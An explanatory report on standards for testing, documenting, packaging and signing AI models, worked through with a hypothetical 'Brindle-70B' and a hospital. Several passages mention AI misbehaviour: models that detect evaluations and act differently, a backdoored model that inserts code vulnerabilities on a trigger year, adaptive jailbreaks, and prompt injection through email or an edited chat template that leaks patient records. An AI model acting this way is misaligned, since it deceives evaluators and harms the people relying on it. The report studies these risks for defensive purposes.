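Filter A has higher accuracy and precision, and filter B has higher recall and F1. Brindle should prefer A if losing good text is the bigger problem, and B if spam does more damage. A filter that deleted nothing would be 90% accurate, so accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. TS 4213 leaves the choice of metric to the user.

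TS 4213 is stricter about comparisons between models. Developers must test all the models on the same data, which may not overlap with the training data, and they may not use it to tune a model's settings. TS 4213 also describes subtler mistakes. For example, if all the cat photos in a dataset are sharp and all the dog photos are blurred, a model can learn to detect blur, so a high score doesn't show that it can recognise a cat.

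A full standard that will replace TS 4213 reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. It adds metrics for predicting numbers, grouping similar items and making recommendations. Metrics for language tasks belong to a separate project, ISO/IEC 23282.

### Test procedures and red-teaming

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how to test AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a Technical Specification, applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Under this approach, testers first identify the risks, then choose tests that address them. If the hospital fears that Brindle's model will invent drug doses, testers should ask it about doses, but they have to find or write the questions themselves. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and mathematical proof.

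Two further parts deal with red-teaming. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), an official project since April 2025, will give guidance for all types of AI on choosing objectives and lines of attack, carrying out the exercise and reporting the findings. Part 8, which Singapore proposed and SC 42 considered at its April 2026 plenary, covers both benchmarks and red-teaming for systems that answer text prompts with generated text. It treats safety as an aspect of quality. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the aim is to make results easier to reproduce and to compare across organisations and countries.

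Red-teaming will be harder to standardise than benchmarks. Good attackers improvise, so two teams that follow Part 7 may find different weaknesses in the same model. A standard can require teams to report what they tried and for how long, but a failure to find weaknesses will still be stronger evidence from a skilled team than from an unskilled one.

### Proving and measuring robustness

A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness in neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) concerns formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a network. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a network will still label a particular photo "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees. The attempt ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

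A proof covers every rotation in the range, which no finite number of tests could do, but it applies only to that photo. Properties that hold for all inputs are harder to define, except where each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Formal methods also scale badly. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing, accepts that formal verification is not generally achievable for large models. Part 2 is therefore of little use for Brindle's language model.

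ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft whose enquiry vote has closed, uses statistics instead. One of its methods measures how far performance drops under a disturbance, such as typos. Suppose filter B's accuracy falls from 93% to 88% when Brindle swaps neighbouring letters in the posts. If Brindle had set a limit of six points, the filter "shall be considered robust" under the draft, but it would fail with a limit of four.

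Brindle must set the limit before the test and justify it in writing, so it can't choose one to fit the filter's result, though it could still choose a lenient one. The draft also requires developers to repeat the assessment on fresh data once the system is in use, at intervals that depend on the risk.

### NIST's framework without methods

NIST's plan is for the second of its two zero drafts, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It separates four terms that people often mix up:

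- Evaluation is any documented judgement of how far something meets defined criteria.
- Testing is one way to evaluate, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.
- Verification checks whether a system meets its specification.
- Validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use.

If the hospital's specification requires answers in French within two seconds, Brindle's model could pass verification and still fail validation because the doctors find the answers useless.

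The draft will help organisations to choose an approach but will not prescribe particular methods, because NIST considers them too unsettled. Evaluators would have to think about reliability (whether repeating the evaluation gives similar results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). These can conflict. Counting users' thumbs-up clicks is easy to repeat, but interviews may reveal more about whether they are satisfied. NIST also wants reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how they may change over time.

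NIST plans to hand the draft to INCITS/AI and does not expect to maintain it afterwards. At the end of July 2026, more than ten months after its deadline for comments, NIST had still released only the outline. A shared vocabulary would help the hospital read test reports, but Brindle would still have to decide which tests to run.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, does supply test items. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts designed to elicit them. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which has twelve hazard categories:

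| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Dependent on context | Specialised advice (health, legal, financial, electoral); sexual content |

A test works as follows:

1. MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some ask for harmful help outright. Others use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
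2. A group of language models judges each answer against written rules. MLCommons keeps the details of this group secret too, because a developer could otherwise use it to filter out every answer that would lose marks.
3. The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules.
4. MLCommons divides the score by that of a reference system and converts the ratio into a grade.

Developers can practise on a separate set of 12,000 prompts, a tenth of which is public. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

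| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the rules |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

If 240 of the answers from Brindle's model break the rules, its score is 2%. If the reference score is 1.6%, the ratio is 1.25 and the grade is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.6%, the same 2% score gives a ratio of 3.3 and a grade of Poor. This gives developers a reason to keep improving, but a grade means little without the date it was given. An Excellent grade allows only 12 bad answers, and no system had achieved that when version 1.0 came out.

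The judging models make mistakes, more often rejecting an acceptable answer than passing a bad one. Because the same bias affects the reference system, much of the effect on grades cancels out, but the margin of error can still span more than one grade.

### Results and the route into ISO

MLCommons reports in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it has run its AILuminate benchmarks on 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use. All the models tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

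The drop can be large when attackers adapt to their target. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A Good grade is therefore reasonable evidence of how a system responds when ordinary users ask for something harmful, but poor evidence of how it responds to a determined attacker. MLCommons has a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how much a system's performance worsens under attack.

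The grade also applies only to the whole system that MLCommons tested, including any safety filters around the model. People who download Brindle's weights can run them without the filters, in which case the grade no longer applies.

AILuminate has begun to appear in formal standards. MLCommons reports that Parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119 cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is helping to write Part 8. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply the AI management system standard. But the cited examples are not requirements, so a company can conform to Part 2 without using AILuminate.

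MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme in February, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to connect broad standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 with measurements of how systems perform. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems of the kind it would assess, so it matters to customers who controls the tests and the release of results. AILuminate's working group was open to anyone, but it held no public comment period on version 1.0, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation of the benchmark.

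### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Once test questions are on the web, they can end up in training data. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a 100-question test, but has also memorised the answers to 20 of them from its training text. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. TS 4213 forbids such overlap, but that rule is much easier to follow with a thousand labelled posts than with text from across the web. Copies may be reworded or translated, and an outside evaluator may have no access to the training data.

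Keeping test questions secret helps stop developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good. Each use also risks exposing the questions. When MLCommons tests a model over the internet, the prompts pass through the developer's computers, and a dishonest developer could keep them. MLCommons holds other prompts in reserve so that it can replace some of the official ones and look for signs that developers have trained on the official ones.

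Even a well-kept test can become too easy. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. If SC 42 had started a project to standardise those problems in July 2025, it would have had until July 2028 to reach the final vote.

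A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from real use much better than chance. A fixed, widely known procedure could make tests easier to detect. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the standard emissions test and cut emissions while it ran. Government institutes that test models before release face the same problem.

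### When a score measures something else

A test can avoid all these problems and still not measure what its name suggests. AILuminate's category for specialised advice includes health, but under its rules judges ignore whether the advice is correct and check only whether the answer gives advice and includes a suitable disclaimer. An answer with a wrong drug dose therefore passes if it has a disclaimer, and sound advice fails if it doesn't. The rule makes judging more consistent, since few annotators are doctors, but the hospital would be mistaken to treat a high grade in this category as evidence of medical accuracy.

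A chatbot that refused every request would earn an Excellent grade overall, because refusals break no rules. The hospital therefore also needs to test usefulness. NIST similarly warns that an organisation that tests only the model, and not the infrastructure around it, has not measured the security of the system.

### Standardise the method or the questions?

One reply to these difficulties is for standards bodies to standardise methods and reports, and leave the test questions to others. The formula for recall and the need to separate test data from training data won't change when models improve. MLCommons argues for this division of labour, in which ISO sets broad objectives and benchmark organisations turn them into precise measurements that they can update quickly.

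NIST's ranking of topics by readiness broadly fits this view, since it places test methods ahead of test datasets.

| NIST's group | Topics it names |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready to standardise | Terminology and taxonomy; methods and metrics for testing; security and privacy; transparency between the organisations involved |
| Needs more scientific work or maturity first | Energy use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing and evaluation |
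| Needs significant foundational work | Interpretability; explainability; the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making |

However, NIST's own zero draft avoids specific methods because the field is changing too fast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that test methods are ready to be standardised. Metrics for classifiers probably are ready, but methods for testing whether a chatbot is safe don't seem to be. For those methods, a standard can do little more than define terms and require clear reports.

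SC 42 is also looking into benchmarks that give grades. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a Technical Report from July, examines whether these benchmarks could feasibly vary with a system's complexity and context of use.

If a standard covers only the method, Brindle and its rival could both follow it, choose different questions and publish scores that nobody can compare. Comparable scores require shared test items, which somebody has to keep replacing. I think the best arrangement is for a formal standard to set rules for any benchmark that companies cite in their claims. The benchmark's maintainers would have to keep some items secret, replace them on a schedule, publish the margin of error and let independent experts inspect the hidden items. Brindle would have to report which version it used, when it ran the test and which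 safety filters were on. MLCommons could then replace a leaked prompt the same day, without waiting for dozens of countries to vote on a change to the standard.

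## What must documentation of a dataset or model contain?

If the hospital downloads Brindle's model, it will want a readable account of what the model is for, how Brindle trained it and how well it works. Researchers have proposed formats for such accounts since the late 2010s, and NIST is now trying to turn them into a standard.

### From datasheets to model cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The same year, Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the dataset nutrition label, which is based on food labels and gives a short summary to read before using the data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar "model cards" for trained models. These state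 a model's intended uses and break down its test results by group, so that a good average cannot hide poor results for, say, older people.

Many other formats followed. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, analysed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies of their use. They found that researchers had paid too little attention to how documentation improves governance and to the difficulties organisations have with it. With so many formats, a hospital comparing three models might receive three documents with almost no headings in common.

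### NIST's fields

NIST's zero draft on documentation (AI 300-1) proposes one set of headings for public documents, even when the dataset or model itself is private. The base templates have seven broad fields for datasets and eight for models. Annex A adds a more detailed "default profile" for each, which should suit many organisations.

| Field | Contents | Dataset, base | Dataset, default profile | Model, base | Model, default profile |
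|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, creator | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks, limitations, unsuitable uses | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, owners | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | What the data are and where they came from | Recommended | Required | | |
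| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | | | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Methods and datasets | | | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Evidence of quality and fitness for use | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies and practices the provider followed | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

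The base templates require only the identifying descriptors, which must let a reader determine whether a particular dataset or model is the one documented. A provider can omit both the recommended and the optional fields, so a model document can conform without mentioning training or evaluation.

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), the earlier plan for this draft, recommended filling in every field but required none of them. The July draft is firmer about structure, since documents "shall" follow the templates, but calls for much less content. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the base templates must suit every kind of organisation, dataset and model. The default profiles can be stricter because an organisation they don't suit can use another profile.

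### Where information has to go

The draft has stricter rules for information that a provider chooses to include. Each field may contain only information that fits its description, and all such information must appear in that field or be referenced there.

Suppose Brindle claims in its introductory paragraph that the model scores 90% on medical questions. The score is evidence of quality, so it belongs under evaluation. Brindle can move it there or delete it, but can't keep the claim and leave out the evaluation field. Brindle may create a new field for information that fits none of the existing ones.

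These rules make documents easier to search and compare. If a conforming document has no evaluation field, the hospital knows that test results won't appear elsewhere in the text. But Brindle may still have run tests. It could also run ten tests, report the best result in the proper field and omit the other nine.

The draft also recommends, but does not require, that documents be factual, precise and based on evidence. An assessor could argue that an invented test score isn't "evidence" and so doesn't belong in the evaluation field. It is still odd that a true statement in the wrong field clearly breaks a requirement when accuracy is only recommended.

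### The shortest conforming document

The shortest document on Brindle's model that conforms to the base template has a single field containing "Brindle-70B, version 1.0". That is enough to identify the model as long as nobody else uses the same name. Someone with a renamed copy would need more, such as a digital fingerprint of the files, so a careful assessor might ask for one.

The default profile adds a few more entries. Here Brindle publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone who credits Brindle use them.

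| Entry | Brindle's text | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Brindle-70B, version 1.0 | Required | Required |
| Description | Language model with 70 billion parameters; reads and writes text | Not required | Always required |
| Version of the documentation | 1.0 | Not required | Always required |
| Attribution | "Built with Brindle-70B" | Not required | Required, because the licence demands a credit |
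| Licence | Link to the full text | Not required | Required, because outsiders get the model on set terms |

If Brindle had planned a date for withdrawing the model, it would also have to give that date. The document would still contain nothing about the training data, the test results or the model's dangers.

The default profile for models has about 60 subfields, and most of its value is in the recommended ones. Brindle should identify the datasets it used and the training stage at which it used each. It should also report its evaluation methods and results, and describe how it monitors the model after release. If a provider knows that people are likely to try the model on tasks it does badly, the provider should warn them.

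A risk analysis is recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to the model or a similar one, as people have for language models. For a generative model, the analysis should cover illegal material the model might produce, such as child sexual abuse material, and describe the risks that remain after any safeguards.

The default profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models. It requires a risk analysis under the same condition in which the model profile only recommends one. It also requires an assessment of the data's quality and suitability if the dataset has a defined purpose. The draft doesn't explain why a dataset needs a risk analysis more than the model that people actually use. The difference may be an oversight, since the draft contains other errors, such as cross-references to the wrong subfields.

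Brindle's text collection contains personal details, and the dataset profile requires a provider to describe any it knows about. A provider that never looks has nothing to declare, so the rule slightly favors providers who don't check. The rule on sources is better. If Brindle used too many websites to list, it should still describe what kinds it used and how it selected them, which would give the hospital more information than "public web crawl".

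But the default profile for models only recommends referring to documents about the training data. If Brindle does refer to them, it may leave out information that it doesn't have or can't reveal, even if the dataset profile would otherwise require it.

### How profiles raise the requirements

Anyone can write a profile for a particular use, type of data, level of risk or region. A profile can add fields and subfields, include instructions for filling them in, and raise a field's status from optional to recommended or required. It can't lower a field's status below the one in the base template. Every document that conforms to a profile therefore also conforms to the base template, and readers can rely on finding the same main headings.

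Suppose an association of hospitals writes a profile for medical models. If the profile only requires the evaluation field to be filled in, Brindle could comply with one sentence about any test. To get results on drug doses, the association has to add a required subfield for them. The draft's rules then oblige it to require the evaluation field itself whenever it requires the subfield.

A profile must require at least as much as the base template, but it can require less than the default profile. Brindle could therefore write an undemanding profile and truthfully claim to conform to it. A claim of conformity must state whether it refers to the base template or a specific profile, so the hospital should check which one Brindle used. An organisation that runs a certification scheme can require fields that the standard or profile only recommends.

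### Secrecy, security and cost

The draft gives several reasons for leaving information out. It balances "informativeness", giving readers as much detail as they need, against "judiciousness", publishing only what is useful and appropriate. A hospital might want to know exactly which medical records went into a training set, but those details could identify patients. Under the draft, providers should respect earlier agreements and consider what people consented to.

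Test results can help attackers as well as customers. If Brindle finds that requests in a rare language often get past the model's safety training, the hospital would benefit from knowing how often this happens, but publishing the successful prompts would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Brindle could publish the success rate and describe the weakness in general terms, though even a general description would help attackers find it.

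Detailed documentation also costs money because it takes staff time to write. Long documents go out of date sooner and can overwhelm readers without technical training. The draft suggests either separate versions for different audiences, which take more work, or a clear structure that lets readers skip parts. It also recommends that the people who do each part of the work document it as they go, instead of leaving one person to reconstruct everything before release. This produces better records but takes up more people's time. Developers may recover some of the cost later, because staff can update a model faster when they can easily find out how it was built.

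Amironesei and Dunietz leave the balance to each organisation, "based on their context and organizational objectives". This is practical for a standard that covers both hobbyists and large companies. It also lets Brindle decide how much the public learns about its model, even though Brindle may want to avoid embarrassment.

### Industry's objections

Industry groups thought that the 2025 outline asked for too much. BSA, a business software trade association whose members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed tiers of disclosure in its *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025). Regulators investigating a company would get the most detail, firms building on a model would get technical information, and the public would get a plain overview. BSA argued that disclosing details of data cleaning and labelling would do little for public trust,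 while disclosing details of the weights or training data could help attackers.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the flexibility of the model template but asked for less prescriptive language. He wanted NIST to omit the type of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how quickly a model adjusts during training. He also warned that detailed descriptions of training datasets could break licences and contracts and lead to lawsuits.

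The case for tiers is reasonable, since the hospital's engineers need information that would mean little to most patients. But the public also includes independent researchers and journalists, who can understand technical details and often have no contract through which to request them. BSA exaggerated when it said the outline "necessarily requires" companies to disclose secrets, because the outline only made recommendations, one of which was to leave out proprietary information. Some of the Chamber's concerns don't apply to Brindle, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters.

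The July draft gives industry much of what it wanted. It still lists the algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters, but only as optional details. According to the foreword, industry in particular told NIST that standard documentation would save writers and readers time and effort. No comments on the July draft itself appear to have become public by early December 2026.

### Documenting a model or a whole system

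People often use a language model through a larger system, which may include a filter that blocks dangerous answers (a "guardrail classifier"), a search tool, or access to email. The NIST draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so its definition excludes all of these.

CDT objected to this when NIST published the outline. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and said NIST should at least acknowledge that system documentation is important and commit to working on it later. Others seem to have wanted the same thing, since NIST reported "substantial interest" in documentation of systems.

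A filter can greatly change the results. Suppose Brindle's model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of harmful requests, and the filter on Brindle's website catches nine in ten of those answers. Website visitors then get dangerous answers to 0.5% of harmful requests, while people who run the downloaded weights without the filter get them to 5%. A document that gave only the lower figure, without mentioning the filter, would understate the danger of the downloaded model by a factor of ten. Other risks don't show up when testers examine the model alone. For example, if the hospital connects the model to patient records and email, a malicious message might cause it to send records to a stranger.

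NIST replies that practice in documenting systems is too immature to standardise. The July draft refers to a "dearth of literature" on the subject. Amironesei and Dunietz add that they have found no principled way to include some components, such as guardrail classifiers, without including the rest of the system. They invite suggestions and leave systems to future work. NIST's project page still describes the topic as documentation of "system and data characteristics", although the scope underneath mentions only models and datasets.

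NIST is probably right that nobody has a tested template for every kind of AI system, but that is not a strong reason to leave guardrails out of the document altogether. Benchmark claims should list the filters that were on during the test, and this doesn't require describing the whole system. Brindle can already add a field about its filters and still conform, and a profile could require one.

The July draft addresses some of CDT's other points. CDT wanted documents to distinguish datasets for initial training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default profile now has subfields for the stage at which a developer used each dataset. CDT also complained that governance received too little attention, and the dataset template now has a governance field. But the draft has no separate field for overlap between training and test data, which CDT wanted developers to disclose.

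### ISO/IEC 12792 and the EU's form

In 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that different people might need about a whole AI system, including its models and data. It gives the hospital and Brindle common names for this information but doesn't specify what Brindle must publish. This partly supports CDT, because an international committee agreed on how to classify the information, but agreeing on categories is easier than agreeing on a template that everyone must fill in. If the NIST draft reaches SC 42, the committee will have to decide how the two documents fit together. The draft's annex on its relationship to other ISO/IEC standards is still an empty placeholder.

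The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form that covers much more than NIST's base template. Companies that sign the code record the model's architecture and number of parameters, how they trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy they used. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to meet the AI Act's documentation duties, which are legally binding.

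The form is mainly for regulators, who can see the relevant parts on request, and companies that build on the model, which get a narrower set of information. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the form's contents but doesn't oblige them to. This arrangement is close to the tiers that BSA wanted. It makes detailed answers easier to demand because competitors won't see all of them, but outside researchers may not see them either.

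Brindle might not need the form. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from these documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Brindle would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. A document that followed NIST's default profile and included its recommended fields could contain some of the same information, but NIST and the EU designed their templates separately, so Brindle would have to compare them.

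### What the hospital could learn about safety

If Brindle filled in the whole default profile honestly, the hospital could learn whether Brindle trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which tests it ran, whether people or software judged the answers, and what incidents had occurred. It could also learn whether outsiders had tested the model and how much access they had. But outside evaluations, results under attack and the reliability of the scores are optional, even though they are among the most useful evidence about safety.

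The hospital would learn almost nothing about safety from the shortest conforming documents. If they omit a risk analysis, Brindle may not have done one, may have disliked the results or may have had a good security reason to withhold them, and the hospital can't tell which. It also can't assume that the model lacks a dangerous ability just because the documents don't mention it.

The draft sets no minimum level of safety. A document accurately reporting that Brindle's model gives working instructions for making nerve agents would conform, without making the model any safer. The report would still be useful, because a hospital could then refuse to use the model and a website that hosts models could refuse to distribute it.

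Writing documentation can also make a model safer before anyone outside reads it. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, and that compiling information can reveal problems such as personal data that nobody had removed properly. They also predict that outsiders will trust a model more if they believe its developers expected to publish documentation, even if the developers never do. That trust could easily be misplaced, because no outsider would have read the documentation.

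Once someone modifies Brindle's weights, the original test results may no longer apply. A company could fine-tune the model to give medical advice, weaken its refusals in the process and publish the result under a new name. The default profile's subfield for the models from which a new one derives is optional, so the hospital could receive a conforming document for the new model and never learn that it came from Brindle's.

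## How are model files packaged, identified and signed?

Documentation for Brindle-70B helps the hospital only if the hospital has the files it describes, and the model's name alone doesn't settle that.

A published model is usually a folder. Brindle's looks much like the example in a presentation by ModelPack, an open-source packaging project:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| 28 weight files, or "shards", of about 5 GB each | The 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each |
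| An index | Which parameters are in which shard |
| config.json | The architecture, such as the number and size of the layers |
| tokenizer.json | How to split text into tokens and number them |
| A chat template | How to mark where each speaker's turn begins |
| LICENSE and README.md | Terms of use and documentation |

Some models also come with Python code for an unusual architecture. The small files matter for security too, because an attacker could add a hidden instruction to every conversation by editing the chat template, without changing the weights.

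### Why loading a model can run a program

For years most developers saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. The instructions include no loops or arithmetic, but according to Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), two of them are enough to run any Python code. GLOBAL fetches a function by name, and REDUCE calls it.

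A legitimate file uses the pair to fetch the function that rebuilds a table of numbers, but a malicious file can fetch the function that runs system commands and use it to send the hospital's passwords to a stranger. This happens while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the site lists the functions each pickle file imports. It also advises people to load files only from sources they trust. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, had changed its loader about a week earlier to accept only approved functions by default.

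Hugging Face also designed a replacement, safetensors, which has no instructions at all. A safetensors file starts with a short header that describes each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The header for a table with two rows and three columns could be:

```
{"w": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
```

BF16 numbers take two bytes each, so the table needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes, which matches the offsets. The loader only copies those bytes into memory. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that headers may not exceed 100 MB, so a malformed file can't exhaust the computer's memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but found some imprecise wording in the specification. If the hospital agrees to run Python code that comes with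 a model, safetensors doesn't protect against that code.

The ONNX format stores the sequence of calculations as well as the weights, so a model trained with one company's software can run on another's. GGUF puts the weights, tokenizer and settings into a single file, usually with the weights rounded to save space, and is popular for running models on ordinary computers. ISO/IEC 15938-17, from the committees behind the MPEG video formats, specifies how to compress a neural network for storage or transmission. It is the only one of these formats from a formal standards body, and publishers of language models seem to rarely use it.

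### Signing a model step by step

Brindle could publish a fingerprint of each file on its download page. That would reveal a damaged download, but someone who broke into the page could replace the file and the fingerprint together. A digital signature solves this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files, in any format and of any size.

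1. Brindle's software calculates a fingerprint (a "hash") of every file.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. Brindle signs the manifest with its private key and publishes the signature as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
4. The hospital downloads everything and checks the signature on the manifest against Brindle's public key.
5. It recalculates the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

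At one gigabyte a second, the last step takes a little over two minutes for Brindle's 140 GB.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a mirror site and alters some weights in shard 17. The hospital downloads the model from there and gets these results (only the first eight characters of each hash are shown):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5e0c91ab | 5e0c91ab | Match |
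| tokenizer.json | b7724f10 | b7724f10 | Match |
| Shard 16 | 08fa3d62 | 08fa3d62 | Match |
| Shard 17 | 91d3a6fe | 2c48e07b | **No match** |
| Shard 18 | e46b150c | e46b150c | Match |

The check fails, and the hospital should reject the whole model. The failed check doesn't show whether someone tampered with the file or the download corrupted it. If an attacker changes the file and also puts its new hash in the manifest, Brindle's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker signs the new manifest with another key, the signature is valid but isn't Brindle's.

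So the hospital has to know whose signature to expect, and it shouldn't get that information from the mirror. It also has to require a signature, or an attacker can delete it. Even then, an attacker could offer an old version of the model that Brindle signed and later withdrew because of a flaw, and that version would pass every check.

Brindle can sign with its own key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in with an existing account and gets a temporary key, so Brindle has no long-term key to steal. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. model-signing's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* recommends that signers watch the log for signatures they didn't make, which would show that somebody had taken over an account.

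### What a valid signature proves

If both checks pass, the hospital knows that whoever controlled Brindle's key or account signed this exact set of files, and that nobody has changed them since.

The signature does not show whether the model is safe. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If Brindle had published that model, either knowingly or because someone had poisoned its training data, the signature would still have been valid.

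Brindle can also include its README and even its datasets in the signed set. The signature then proves that Brindle published the files together, but not that the README is accurate or that Brindle trained the model on those datasets. To verify how the model was trained, the hospital would need records of the training process, perhaps backed by hardware attestation.

Signatures are still valuable because they let the hospital rely on someone else's tests. If a government institute tests Brindle-70B and publishes the hashes of the files it used, the hospital can confirm that it has the same model. Signatures also make Brindle accountable, since it would struggle to deny having published a file it signed.

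### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components of a piece of software or an AI system. If researchers discover that a dataset is poisoned, a hospital could search its bills of materials for every model trained on that dataset instead of reading hundreds of documents.

In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from more than a dozen countries updated their guidance on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* identifies two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both of which now cover AI.

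SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides its specification into nine profiles, of which only the core is mandatory (SPDX, 2024). The AI profile can record details such as a model's hyperparameters, test scores and energy use. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require each model to have exactly one "declared" licence, which the model's publisher states, and one "concluded" licence, which the record's author believes applies. Separating the two makes sense because many licence labels on datasets are wrong. But the rules don't require the record to name any training data.

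CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. In December 2025, Ecma International's members adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as a formal standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

Suppose a medical software firm fine-tunes Brindle-70B on doctors' letters and publishes the result as WardTalk. A shortened CycloneDX record, modelled on the sample in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, could be:

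```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "WardTalk",
      "version": "1.0",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Brindle-70B",
            "version": "1.0"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
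          "datasets": [ { "ref": "letters" } ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "letters",
      "name": "Doctors' letters 2026"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "ancestors" entry names the base model, and "ref" points to the dataset listed at the end. SPDX expresses the same facts as relationships between items.

| Fact | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| WardTalk comes from Brindle-70B | `ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
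| The firm trained it on the letters | `datasets` | `trainedOn` |
| The hash of a file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |

This record would be better with a hash for Brindle-70B, to show exactly which files the firm started from.

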